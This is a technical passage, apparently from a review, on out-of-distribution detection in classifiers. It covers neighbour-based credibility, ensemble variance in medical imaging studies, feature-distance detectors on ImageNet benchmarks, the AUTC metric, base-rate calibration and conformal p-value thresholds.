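*Deep k-Nearest Neighbors* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2018) applies a similar idea to images. It uses the internal representations of a neural network, which turns an image into a new list of numbers at each layer. At each layer, the method finds the 75 training images whose representations are closest to the test image's. For each possible label, it then counts how many neighbours, across all layers, have a different label.

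The method turns this count into a number between 0 and 1 using a calibration set of 750 or 850 images held out of training. For each calibration image, it counts the neighbours that disagree with the image's true label. A candidate label's support is the share of calibration images with at least as many disagreeing neighbours as the test image has for that label. The method predicts the label with the most support and reports that support, a kind of p-value, as the prediction's "credibility".

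In a hypothetical four-layer network, each image has 300 neighbours in total across the layers. If the best label for one image has 20 disagreeing neighbours, and 600 of 750 calibration images have 20 or more, the credibility is 80%. If the best label for another image has 180 disagreeing neighbours, and only 15 calibration images have 180 or more, the credibility is 2%.

Papernot and McDaniel compared credibility with softmax confidence on two kinds of OOD images.

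| Training images | OOD images | Mean credibility | Mean softmax confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Typeface letters | 6% | 33% |
| Handwritten digits | Digits rotated by 45° | 9% | 31% |
| House numbers | Objects and animals | 15% | 52% |
| House numbers | House numbers rotated by 45° | 18% | 33% |

Credibility was much lower than softmax confidence in every case, and using it hardly changed prediction accuracy. But the two scores are not on the same scale. Softmax confidence was above 80% for most ordinary test images, so it also fell a long way on the OOD images, while credibility was already low for many of the ordinary house numbers. False alarm and miss rates therefore can't be calculated from the means alone.

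Like any score that uses labels without distances, credibility can also be high for an image unlike the training data. Every image has 75 nearest neighbours at each layer, however strange it is. If a network trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane, and the nearest neighbours all happen to be cats, no neighbour has a label other than "cat" and the credibility is 100%. Conversely, an untidy digit that could be a 4 or a 9 may get low credibility although it comes from the training distribution.

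### Repeated predictions in two medical studies

Prediction variation, which doesn't require neighbours, measures how much the answers differ when a model, or a group of models, predicts the same input several times. The different answers can come from dropout, which switches off random parts of a network on each run, or from a deep ensemble, a group of networks trained separately from different random starting points.

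*Accurate diagnosis of lymphoma on whole-slide histopathology images using deep learning* (Syrykh, Abreu and colleagues, 2020) used dropout in a network that distinguishes follicular lymphoma, a cancer, from follicular hyperplasia, a benign condition that can look very similar. On familiar slides, the variance of the predictions indicated errors well. At two image resolutions, after the 10% of slides with the highest variance were removed, the network found every lymphoma in the remaining slides and called about 2% of the benign ones cancerous.

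Syrykh and colleagues had to remove 36% of cases to reach the best accuracy with a single threshold, but only 23% with a separate threshold for each predicted diagnosis. Separate thresholds were more efficient because the network's certainty was generally higher for lymphoma than for hyperplasia.

They also trained networks only on slides from their own hospital and tested them on slides from elsewhere, where laboratories stain tissue differently. The networks separated the two diagnoses perfectly on internal slides (AUROC of 1.0) but poorly on external ones (0.63 to 0.69). A hard rule with a variance threshold of 0.03 removed at most 10% of the internal predictions and more than half of the external ones. If external slides count as OOD, the rule's false alarm rate was at most 10% and its miss rate was just under 50%.

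The rule was less useful than those error rates suggest, because accuracy on the external slides it accepted was between 63% and 69%, no better than on all external slides together. Low variance on an unfamiliar slide therefore did not indicate a correct diagnosis. Syrykh and colleagues regard the threshold as a temporary measure, useful mainly for collecting unfamiliar slides to add to the training data.

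The second study is less favourable still. In *Critical evaluation of deep neural networks for wrist fracture detection*, Raisuddin, Vaattovaara and colleagues (2021) trained networks on 1,946 ordinary cases and tested them on two groups from the same hospital, one of 207 ordinary cases and one of 105 hard cases, in which doctors had needed a CT scan to decide whether the wrist was broken. The AUROC for detecting fractures was 0.99 on the ordinary cases and 0.84 on the hard ones. It was 0.97 for the two groups combined, so the combined figure alone would not have shown the drop on hard cases.

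The variance among nine networks distinguished the hard cases from the ordinary ones with an AUROC of only 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.56 to 0.68). Smaller ensembles did no better.

A likely reason is that many of the hard X-rays do not look unusual. Two radiologists who found 99% or more of the fractures in the ordinary cases found only 40% in the hard ones, and in some images the fracture was not visible. When an image shows no sign of a fracture, all nine networks will predict a normal wrist, so the variance of their predictions will be low. Ensembles may also be able to do better than this result suggests, because Raisuddin and colleagues trained these nine networks from scratch, whereas their main networks had first been trained on general images.

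### Ambiguity and unfamiliarity

A model's prediction can be uncertain for two reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the input, as when a blurred picture could show a cat or a dog. Epistemic uncertainty comes from having too little training data, which leaves several models equally plausible. More data of the same kind reduces only epistemic uncertainty.

Predictive entropy and mutual information are two common measures of uncertainty in an ensemble. Predictive entropy measures the uncertainty of the ensemble's average prediction. For two classes, it ranges from 0 bits for complete certainty to 1 bit for an even split. Mutual information subtracts the average entropy of the individual models' predictions from the predictive entropy, so it measures only how far the models differ from one another.

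| Input | Probability of "cat", model 1 | Probability of "cat", model 2 | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred cat or dog | 50% | 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Airplane, models disagree | 100% | 0% | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Airplane, models agree | 99% | 99% | 0.08 bits | 0 |

Predictive entropy gives the blurred ID picture and the first airplane the same score. *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (2025) concludes that entropy is a reliable OOD score only when the ID data contain no ambiguous inputs. *Logit Disagreement* (2025) gives an example with a set of handwritten digits, some of them ambiguous, which the entropy of ordinary networks could not separate well from pictures of clothing.

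Mutual information solves this problem in the table because it is zero for the blurred picture. It seems to work less well on real data. *Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (2026) reports results for pictures of faces whose expressions several people had labelled. An aleatoric score identified the faces that people disagreed about with an AUROC of 0.897, as it should. But the epistemic score, which ideally would not respond to ambiguity, reached 0.861 on the same task. A threshold on either score would flag many ordinary faces with ambiguous expressions. The paper argues that no single number can separate ambiguous ID faces from OOD inputs, which is a reason to use rules that combine two scores.

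Whether it is useful to flag ambiguous inputs depends on the purpose of the flag. A doctor deciding which diagnoses to check wants to see the ambiguous ones. For an engineer checking whether a hospital's new scanner has changed the images, each ambiguous but ordinary image is a false alarm. Unfamiliar inputs are also not always hard to predict. Aniceto and colleagues found that 62 test molecules lay outside the range of the training molecules that had followed the same path through their decision tree. The model was right for 72.6% of them, compared with 67.7% of the molecules inside the range. With so few molecules the difference could be chance, but there is no sign that the unfamiliar ones were harder to predict.

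The second airplane is a more serious problem because both measures give it a low score. Li and colleagues argue that models should agree on such inputs more often as the ID training data grow, because fewer models remain plausible. In the limit, all the plausible models make the same predictions, even for inputs that none of them has seen, so epistemic uncertainty disappears even though OOD inputs still exist.

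The argument holds in the limit, but current ensembles seem to be some way from that limit. *probly* (2026) tested uncertainty methods with a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs. A deep ensemble clearly outperformed a single network on average across near-OOD and far-OOD test sets. Evidential models, which try to estimate epistemic uncertainty with one network, were among the worst methods tested.

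How well disagreement detects OOD inputs also depends on how it is measured. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025), mutual information separated OOD images from a standard set of small photographs better than two other epistemic measures, though the paper cautions that the ranking may depend on the kind of shift. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) finds that, at least for classes with a natural order, measures based on entropy are better than measures based on variance at detecting OOD inputs, but not at detecting errors. Both medical studies used variance, so a different measure might have improved their results somewhat, but it could not have helped with inputs on which all the predictions agreed.

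### Distance as a check on uncertainty estimates

If models can agree about an input that is unlike their training data, the input's distance from that data might show where their agreement is misleading. Hosni, Gillet and Marchese Robinson (2026) tested this on chemical data in *Explicit Applicability Domain Calculations*. They wanted to know whether uncertainty estimates match actual errors, which is separate from whether predictions are accurate.

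Their applicability domain rule uses structural similarity alone. It calculates each molecule's average distance to its three nearest training molecules, and flags a new molecule if this average is at least 1.64 standard deviations above the mean for the training molecules. This would flag 5% of ID molecules if the averages followed a normal distribution. In practice, the rule flagged 0% to 16% of randomly held-out molecules, depending on the dataset.

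Hosni and colleagues estimated uncertainty with random forests, which are large groups of decision trees. For numerical properties, they computed an interval around each prediction that should contain the measured value 68% of the time. The interval widens as the trees disagree more, so it reflects variation among predictions on a graded scale. For yes-or-no properties, they computed a calibrated probability.

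They applied all this to 45 public datasets from the ChEMBL and Tox21 collections and to two datasets from the agrochemical company Syngenta. The test molecules either came from a later date than the training molecules or belonged to different structural clusters. The table gives the share of datasets (or, for Syngenta, of time periods) in which performance was worse for flagged molecules than for accepted ones. The figures are ranges because the study used several performance measures and, in some cases, more than one test set.

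| Data | Molecules flagged | Predictions worse | Uncertainty estimates worse | Estimates worse and statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChEMBL, active or inactive | 57–96% | 67–83% | 25–92% | 0–50% |
| Tox21, toxic or not | 2–4% | 25–100% | 67–100% | 0% |
| ChEMBL, strength of activity | 0–90% | 85–100% | 60–95% | 0–20% |
| Syngenta, persistence in soil | 15–39% | 0–75% | 75–100% | 0% |
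| Syngenta, solubility in fat versus water | 15–39% | 100% | 50–100% | 0–100% |

Estimates were usually worse for the flagged molecules, but the evidence is weaker than the upper ends of these ranges suggest. The 100% in the last row refers to the width of the intervals, which were wider for flagged molecules in all four time periods. A reliable method should produce wider intervals when predictions get worse, so the extra width is not a sign of unreliability. Interval width was also the only measure with significant results in the third row. The 92% in the first row comes from a score that also gets worse when predictions are merely less accurate. The 25% comes from a measure that compares stated probabilities directly with observed frequencies.

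The share of measured values that fell inside the intervals is easier to interpret. For the Syngenta solubility data, it reached the intended 68% for accepted molecules in two of the four time periods and came very close in a third, but it never reached 68% for flagged molecules. For the ChEMBL activity data, the average share was lower for flagged molecules about 75% of the time, but it never quite reached 68%, even for accepted molecules. A simple distance rule therefore finds some of the cases where agreement among the trees is misleading, but misses others.

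Because this rule ignores labels, it also can't detect an activity cliff inside the domain. Across the public yes-or-no datasets, predictions for accepted molecules were better than chance in 76% of 240 results, compared with 46% for flagged molecules. Activity cliffs may explain some of the failures among accepted molecules. Others probably occurred because the test sets had very few positive cases. One test set had three active molecules out of 279.

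## Nearest-neighbour detection on image benchmarks

Image researchers often measure distances between features, the numbers that a trained network computes from an image just before its final classification layer. Distances between pixels would work poorly, because moving a cat slightly to the left changes most of the pixels but not what the picture shows. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) applied the *k*-th-neighbour distance to network features, and later detectors are often compared with this method.

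### How the detector works

1. Pass every training image through the trained network and record its features. There are 512 per image in their network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and 2,048 in their network for ImageNet.
2. Divide each image's features by their overall length (the square root of the sum of their squares). This puts every image on a sphere of radius 1.
3. Do the same with the new image, and measure its straight-line distance to every training image.
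4. Take the distance to the *k*-th nearest training image as the OOD score.
5. Flag the image if its score exceeds a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images.

The second step, normalisation, matters because ID images tend to have longer feature vectors than OOD images, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in similar directions. Suppose the nearest training vector has length 10. An ID image of length 10 at an angle of 70° to it is 11.5 away, while an OOD image of length 2 at 90° is only 10.2 away. After normalisation, the distances are 1.15 and 1.41, so the ID image is closer, as it should be. On ImageNet, normalisation reduced the miss rate by 61 percentage points.

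Sun and colleagues tried values of *k* from 1 to 5,000 and chose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet. These are far larger than the values of 3 to 15 in the chemical studies, but the training sets are larger too. When they kept only a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, the best *k* fell from 1,000 to 10, and the miss rate hardly changed. The best *k* is therefore roughly a fixed share of the training data.

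### The results in 2022

Sun and colleagues compared their score with softmax confidence and with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image lies from the centre of the nearest class, adjusted for that class's spread in each direction. The Mahalanobis method assumes that the features of each class follow a normal distribution, and a statistical test rejected this assumption for their network. They also compared standard training with contrastive training, which explicitly pulls images of the same class together in feature space.

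The table gives miss rates at a false alarm rate of 5%, averaged over five OOD datasets for CIFAR-10 and four for ImageNet.

| Training | Score | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Softmax confidence | 58% | 67% |
| Standard | Mahalanobis distance | 38% | 87% |
| Standard | *k*-th-neighbour distance | 29% | 55% |
| Contrastive | Mahalanobis distance | 17% | 63% |
| Contrastive | *k*-th-neighbour distance | 11% | 38% |

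The paper's main result is a drop in the miss rate on ImageNet from 63% to 38%. Both figures use the same contrastive network, so the improvement comes from the score alone. But with standard training, the new score was only about 2 points better on ImageNet than ODIN, an older method based on softmax confidence, which missed 56%, so the good results needed both the score and a suitable network.

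The averages also combine very different results from individual OOD datasets. The best ImageNet detector in the table missed 16% of texture images but 59% of images of places.

Adjusting for local density did not help on the contrastive CIFAR-10 features. The Local Outlier Factor, which compares a point's density with that of its neighbours, missed 40% of OOD images, while the plain distance missed 11%. This adjustment helps when ordinary inputs differ greatly in density, as in the example of the two chemical families. Contrastive training may leave smaller differences to correct, though Sun and colleagues did not test this explanation.

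### Near-OOD and far-OOD images in recent comparisons

Most later comparisons use OpenOOD, a collection of datasets and detectors with a common test procedure. *OpenOOD* (2022) defines near-OOD datasets as those with only a semantic shift, meaning new classes in a similar style of picture. Far-OOD datasets also have an obvious covariate shift. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, the near-OOD images are small photographs from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD images include handwritten digits and house numbers. The distinction is less clear for ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes cover so much that, according to *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023), separating near from far by the meaning of the labels is hard or ambiguous. The near-OOD group is still harder, often with a much lower AUROC.

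In *OODD*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested nine detectors, including the *k*-th-neighbour distance and their own method, on these datasets. All nine used networks with standard training. The table gives the miss rate at a 5% false alarm rate for the *k*-th-neighbour distance and for the best of the nine in each column.

| Training images | Near-OOD, *k*-th neighbour | Near-OOD, best of nine | Far-OOD, *k*-th neighbour | Far-OOD, best of nine |
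|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34% | 34% | 24% | 17% |
| CIFAR-100 | 61% | 55% | 54% | 25% |
| ImageNet, 200 classes | 60% | 54% | 27% | 21% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 classes | 71% | 65% | 34% | 25% |

The *k*-th-neighbour distance is still competitive on CIFAR-10, but on the full ImageNet it misses 71% of near-OOD images, slightly more than a detector that uses only the largest raw class score (68%). The best of the nine detectors misses about two-thirds.

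These figures are miss rates if they follow the paper's own definition of FPR95, but OpenOOD's convention is somewhat uncertain. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical benchmarks that adopts OpenOOD's metrics, describes them as treating OOD as the positive class, yet sets the FPR95 threshold to accept 95% of ID data. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) lists OpenOOD among the papers that treat ID as positive. If the calculation treated OOD as positive, 71% is instead the false alarm rate at which the detector catches 95% of near-OOD images, which would be an equally poor result.

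Yang and colleagues' own detector did best on all the far-OOD sets except the one for the full ImageNet. In addition to computing the nearest-neighbour score, it stores the features of the most suspicious images it has seen during use, and it treats a new image as more likely to be OOD if it resembles them. If the store is too large, it fills with ID images and detection gets worse. Detection also depends on the order in which images arrive. In a test with a CIFAR-100 network and three kinds of OOD image arriving one after another, the miss rate for house numbers was 8% when they came first and about 18% when they came later. The detector can therefore flag an image on one day and not on another, although the training data and the network have not changed.

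Other recent methods retrain the network. *RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) trains it to rank the other classes in a consistent order below the top one, and then looks for images that break this order. Averaged over three training sets, it came second on near-OOD images and third on far-OOD images in a comparison with 34 other methods. One of the methods ahead of it was outlier exposure, which includes examples of OOD images in training.

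No single score is best in every setting. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 20 scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* and argue that the network's features matter more than the score. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD images, while scores based on the geometry of the features, including one guided by nearest neighbours, became more competitive as the images grew less similar to the training data. On vision transformers, a different family of scores did best. The results of Sun and colleagues partly fit the view that features matter more, since contrastive training reduced the miss rate of both distance scores. However, a more accurate classifier does not necessarily have better features for OOD detection. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) found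 almost no overall correlation (−0.04) between a network's accuracy on ID images and its FPR95.

The benchmarks may also somewhat overstate how well detectors perform. Yang and colleagues chose *k* using OpenOOD's validation images, which come from Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks and from OpenImage-O for the ImageNet ones. Both collections also supply test images. The validation and test sets share no individual images, but developers who tune a detector this way have already seen the kind of OOD image used in the test, which they can't count on in deployment.

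### One threshold for every kind of OOD image

A detector in use applies a single threshold to every input, so Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested how well one threshold works for each of two detectors trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN and SNGP. SNGP is a network designed so that distances between its features reflect distances between images. They set each detector's threshold to accept 95% of ID images and used it on three OOD datasets. The table also gives AUTC, their proposed metric, for which lower is better.

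| Detector | OOD images | AUROC | AUTC | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Tiny ImageNet | 99.1% | 33.6% | 4% |
| ODIN | Scenes | 97.9% | 35.2% | 11% |
| ODIN | House numbers | 89.9% | 40.4% | 51% |
| SNGP | Tiny ImageNet | 97.4% | 26.4% | 14% |
| SNGP | Scenes | 99.1% | 16.1% | 5% |
| SNGP | House numbers | 99.1% | 18.3% | 5% |

With one threshold, ODIN's miss rate ranges from 4% to 51% across the OOD datasets. The false alarm rate is 5% in every row because it depends only on the ID images, so a developer who checks only false alarms would not notice the variation in misses. Setting the threshold with a fourth OOD dataset, CIFAR-100, reduced ODIN's miss rate on house numbers to 17% but raised its false alarm rate to 20%.

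*Model-free Test Time Adaptation for Out-Of-Distribution Detection* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives a simple example of the same problem. ID scores are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and OOD scores with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5. A threshold of 1.96 misses nearly half of the OOD inputs. Lowering it to 1.35 reduces the misses to 10% but raises the false alarm rate to 9%. The example slightly exaggerates the problem, because a threshold of 1.96 gives a 5% false alarm rate only if the rule also flags unusually low scores. If the rule flags only high scores, the 5% threshold is 1.64, which misses 24% of the OOD inputs. The developer could not have known any of these miss rates without knowing the OOD distribution. The paper cites a theorem that no method can reliably detect OOD data from ID data alone without further assumptions.

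A larger test set does not solve this problem, because the measured FPR95 depends much more on which OOD images a benchmark includes than on how many. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026) presents a set of only 655 OOD images and calculates the resulting uncertainty in FPR95. If a detector truly misses a share *p* of such images, the standard error of the measured share is √(*p*(1 − *p*)/655), which is at most 1.95 percentage points. Across random subsets of 655 images from larger OOD datasets, the measured rates had a standard deviation of only 1.4 to 1.8 points, while the spread between datasets was 12.7 to 16.4 points.

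In *OOD-RL-Bench*, some detectors separated normal from anomalous scores well but raised alarms late because their scores were slow to cross the threshold set for deployment.

### The area under the threshold curve

AUTC stands for "area under the threshold curve" and requires scores between 0 and 1. It is the average of the areas under two curves, which plot the false alarm rate and the miss rate against the threshold. A detector that gives every ID image 0 and every OOD image 1 has an AUTC of 0, and a detector whose scores are unrelated to whether an image is ID or OOD has an AUTC of 0.5.

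Humblot-Renaux and colleagues illustrate the purpose of AUTC with two imaginary detectors. The second has a higher AUROC than the first (99.0% against 98.5%) and a lower FPR95 (4.0% against 7.2%). AUTC, for which lower is better, favours the first (20.9% against 27.1%). The first detector's ID and OOD scores lie further apart on average, so setting its threshold slightly wrong should cause fewer extra errors.

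The same reversal occurs with real data in the Tiny ImageNet rows of the table. ODIN has the better AUROC and SNGP has the better AUTC, but SNGP does worse in practice. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, SNGP misses 14% of OOD images and ODIN misses 4%. On the other two datasets, SNGP is better by every measure.

A little algebra shows why AUTC can mislead. The area under the false alarm curve equals the average ID score, and the area under the miss curve equals one minus the average OOD score. Therefore

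AUTC = (1 − (average OOD score − average ID score)) / 2.

AUTC depends only on the gap between the average ID and OOD scores, so it can be low for a detector that makes many errors. For example, hypothetical detector A gives every ID image a score of 0.4 and every OOD image 0.6. Hypothetical detector B gives 90% of ID images a score of 0 and the rest 1, and gives 90% of OOD images a score of 1 and the rest 0.

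| Detector | Average ID score | Average OOD score | AUROC | AUTC | Lowest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.6 | 100% | 40% | None, with a threshold of 0.5 |
| B | 0.1 | 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 10% false alarms and 10% misses |

Detector B has by far the better AUTC, but A is the better detector for anyone who can set a threshold of 0.5. Stretching A's scores so that 0.4 becomes 0 and 0.6 becomes 1 would reduce its AUTC to 0 without changing its ranking or the decisions available to the user. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC is sensitive to such transformations, and they leave open whether a wider gap makes detection more robust. They recommend also reporting error rates at one threshold fixed across all OOD datasets. The public OOD detection library pytorch-ood includes AUTC in its metrics module (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*), so other researchers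 can easily compute it.

AUTC also conflicts with calibration. If an image has a 50% chance of being OOD, a calibrated score should be 0.5, but AUTC rewards scores close to 0 or 1.

### From a distance to a probability

A distance of 1.2 on the feature sphere is not a probability. Sun and colleagues give a theoretical argument that connects the two. It starts from Bayes' rule in terms of odds:

odds of OOD = (share of OOD inputs / share of ID inputs) × (OOD density / ID density).

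The density is the concentration of images around the new image's position in feature space. The *k*-th-neighbour distance *r* gives an estimate of this density for ID images. Since *k* of the *n* training images lie within *r*, the ID density is roughly *k*/*n* divided by the volume of that neighbourhood. The volume grows as *r* to the power of *m* − 1, where *m* is the number of features, so a larger distance means a lower ID density and higher odds that the new image is OOD.

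The OOD density is unknown, so Sun and colleagues assume that OOD images are equally likely everywhere outside the region where ID images are dense, and never occur inside it. Under this assumption, a threshold on the distance makes the same decisions as the best possible classifier based on the estimated densities.

The theoretical result depends heavily on the assumption, because Sun and colleagues place the edge of the dense region exactly at the detector's threshold. No OOD image can then lie on the accepting side, so the theory implies a miss rate of zero. In their experiments, the ImageNet detector with contrastive training missed 38% of OOD images, and a version that also limits unusually high feature values still missed 26%. The argument explains why a longer distance is evidence that an image is OOD, but it doesn't give usable probabilities. Sun and colleagues don't claim that it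 does, and describe the theory as complementary to the experiments.

Dropping the assumption about the dense region and treating OOD images as equally likely everywhere avoids the implied zero, but makes the probabilities depend heavily on the number of features, which the theory takes from the size of the network's last layer. With 512 features, the odds that an image is OOD grow as *r* to the power of 511. Increasing the distance by 1% multiplies the odds by about 160, which would raise a 50% probability to 99.4%. Features probably vary in far fewer independent directions, and with a power of 10, the same increase would raise the probability from 50% to only about 52%.

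The usual practical alternative is to fit a logistic curve to the scores of labelled ID and OOD examples:

probability of OOD = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *b* × distance)).

The fitting procedure chooses *a* and *b* to match the labels as closely as possible. With *a* = −12 and *b* = 10, distances of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.4 give probabilities of 12%, 50% and 88% that an input is OOD. This method needs no assumptions about volumes or dimensions, but it assumes that future OOD inputs will have distances like those of the labelled OOD examples. If those examples are images of house numbers at distances around 1.4, and the detector later receives images of unfamiliar animals at 1.0, it will give each animal image a 12% probability of being OOD, however many arrive.

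*phepy* (2025), a study of OOD detectors that produce confidence scores, tests a detector that measures how badly a network reconstructs an input. The detector separated ordinary test inputs from OOD inputs perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but its confidence scores were poorly calibrated and generally too low. AUROC measures only ranking, so a detector can score perfectly and still give 70% to inputs that are all OOD. Training the detector with suitably weighted artificial OOD examples made the calibration almost perfect and reduced the AUROC only slightly. The test used only ordinary test inputs and inputs that were definitely OOD, because only these had certain labels, so it does not show whether the probabilities are right for doubtful inputs, where they would matter most.

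The main comparisons by Sun and colleagues and by Yang and colleagues include no comparable figure for the deep nearest-neighbour detector. Both groups measure detection by FPR95 and AUROC, and rescaling the distances changes neither metric.

### How common OOD inputs are

A calibrated probability also depends on the base rate, the share of inputs that are OOD. In the invented example of neighbour counts, having no neighbours multiplies the odds of OOD by 20. The probability that such an input is OOD is then 69% if 10% of inputs are OOD, and about 17% if 1% are. A developer who fits probabilities on equal numbers of ID and OOD examples would get 95% for the same input, however rare OOD inputs are in deployment.

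Some benchmark metrics have a built-in base rate that is easy to miss. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* defines "detection error" as the lowest share of wrong decisions that any threshold achieves when half of the inputs are OOD. In the invented example, the best threshold by this metric flags every input with fewer than three neighbours and has an error of 17.5%. If only 10% of inputs are OOD, that rule is wrong 19.5% of the time, almost twice as often as a rule that never flags anything. Flagging only inputs with no neighbours would be wrong 7.8% of the time. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025), a survey of detectors for networks of linked data, deals with this problem by reporting precision, the share of alarms that are correct, separately for each share of OOD inputs.

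On ImageNet, the *k*-th-neighbour detector has a false alarm rate of 5% and misses 71% of near-OOD images and 34% of far-OOD images. By the same calculation, its precision would be as follows.

| Share of inputs that are OOD | Alarms correct, near-OOD | Alarms correct, far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 85% | 93% |
| 10% | 39% | 59% |
| 1% | 6% | 12% |

An operator who knows the new base rate can correct a probability without refitting the curve, by multiplying the odds by the new prior odds and dividing by the old ones. For a logistic curve, this changes only the constant *a*. Moving from equal numbers of in-distribution and OOD inputs to 1% OOD lowers *a* by about 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, so in the earlier example the distance that gives a probability of 50% rises from 1.2 to about 1.66. The correction works only if the OOD inputs are of the same kind as the labelled examples. If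 the labelled examples were far-OOD and the 1% in use are near-OOD images, the factor of 20 is also wrong, and adjusting the base rate does not correct it.

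## Setting the threshold with conformal p-values

A calibrated OOD probability requires labelled OOD examples and a base rate, and developers often have neither, but controlling false alarms requires only ID data. Developers of image detectors usually choose a threshold that accepts 95% of some held-out ID images, and assume it will also accept 95% of future ID images. Conformal p-values make this step precise and give a proven bound on the false alarm rate. The bound holds for any OOD score, from a neighbour count to the output of a large network.

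Conformal methods began with work by Vovk and co-workers in the late 1990s. In *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021) studied how these methods behave in OOD detection, especially when a detector tests many inputs against the same calibration set.

### Ranking a new input

The method has five steps:

1. Split the ID data in two, and train the detector on the first part only.
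2. Compute the OOD scores of the second part, the calibration set of *n* inputs.
3. Compute the new input's score, and count the calibration inputs that score at least as high.
4. Compute *p* = (1 + that count) / (*n* + 1).
5. Flag the input if *p* is at most α, the highest acceptable false alarm rate.

Bates and colleagues use scores that are lower for unusual inputs, so they count the calibration scores at or below the test input's score, which gives the same result.

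Suppose there are 99 calibration inputs and α is 0.05. If three of them score at least as high as the new input, *p* is 4/100 = 0.04 and the rule flags it. If five do, *p* is 0.06 and the rule accepts it. This is still a hard rule, with its threshold at the fifth-highest calibration score.

The added 1 counts the new input. Without it, an input that scored above the whole calibration set would get a *p* of zero, and the rule would flag it however small α was. But with 99 calibration inputs, a new ID input will have the highest score of the 100 one time in 100, so its *p* should then be 0.01. The smallest possible *p* is 1/(*n* + 1), so a rule with 99 calibration inputs and an α of 0.005 can never flag anything. Papernot and McDaniel calculate their credibility score in nearly the same way, but from counts of disagreeing neighbours and without the added 1.

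A *p* of 0.02 means that only about 2% of ID inputs would score so high, not that the input has a 2% chance of being ID. In the invented example of neighbour counts, an input without neighbours gets a *p* of about 0.02 if the calibration set is large. When OOD inputs become rarer, the input's probability of being OOD drops from 69% to 17%, but its *p* stays the same because the calculation does not use how common OOD inputs are or how they score.

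### Why the false alarm rate is at most α

The proof requires the calibration inputs and the new ID input to be exchangeable, which means every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. Cards dealt from a shuffled deck are also exchangeable, although they are not independent.

The new input's score and the *n* calibration scores form a pool of *n* + 1 scores. For each score in the pool, we count the scores that are at least as high, including the score itself. The new input's count divided by *n* + 1 equals *p*.

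Let *K* be α(*n* + 1), rounded down to a whole number, and call a member "extreme" if its count is at most *K*. At most *K* members can be extreme. All the extreme members score at least as high as the lowest-scoring one, so its count includes every extreme member, and that count is at most *K*.

If the new input is ID, exchangeability makes it equally likely to be any of the *n* + 1 members. The probability that it is extreme is therefore at most *K*/(*n* + 1), which is at most α. The rule flags exactly the extreme inputs, so it flags an ID input with probability at most α. Without ties, there are exactly *K* extreme members, and the probability is exactly *K*/(*n* + 1). With 99 calibration inputs and an α of 0.05, *K* is 5 and the probability is 5%.

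The proof works for any score, however poor, as long as the developer fixed the score without using the calibration set. Reusing training data for calibration breaks this condition. For example, with a nearest-neighbour score, training points that count as their own neighbours make the calibration scores too low. New ID inputs then look unusual by comparison, and the rule raises too many false alarms.

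### The rate for one calibration set

The 5% false alarm rate in this example is an average over possible calibration sets. A hospital that collects one calibration set and uses it for years has a fixed threshold, and its false alarm rate may be higher or lower than 5%.

For continuous scores, we know the exact distribution of this rate. If we replace each calibration score with the share of all ID inputs that score higher, the 99 scores become 99 random numbers distributed uniformly between 0 and 1. The threshold is the fifth-highest score, so the false alarm rate is the fifth-smallest of these numbers. It follows a Beta(5, 95) distribution, with a mean of 5/100 = 5% and a standard deviation of √(5 × 95 / (100² × 101)), or about 2.2 percentage points. About 44% of calibration sets give a rate above 5%, and about 9% give a rate above 8%.

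In general, the true false alarm rate follows a Beta(*K*, *n* + 1 − *K*) distribution, a result that Bates and colleagues take from work by Vovk. Its relative spread is roughly 1/√(*n*α), so small false alarm rates need large calibration sets. With 1,600 calibration inputs and an α of 1%, only 16 of the inputs lie at or beyond the threshold, and the true rate still has about a 3% chance of being above 1.5%.

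A developer who wants more certainty can use a stricter cutoff on *p*. With 99 calibration inputs, if the detector flags only when *p* is at most 0.02, the true rate follows a Beta(2, 98) distribution and exceeds 5% for about 4% of calibration sets. The last column of this table gives the highest cutoff that keeps the true rate at or below 5% for at least 90% of calibration sets.

| Calibration inputs | Standard deviation of the rate at a cutoff of 0.05 | Cutoff for 90% confidence |
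|---|---|---|
| 99 | 2.2 points | 0.02 |
| 999 | 0.7 points | 0.041 |
| 9,999 | 0.2 points | 0.047 |

With 99 calibration inputs, requiring the extra confidence lowers the average false alarm rate to 2%, so the rule misses more OOD inputs. The increase in misses is very small with 9,999 calibration inputs.

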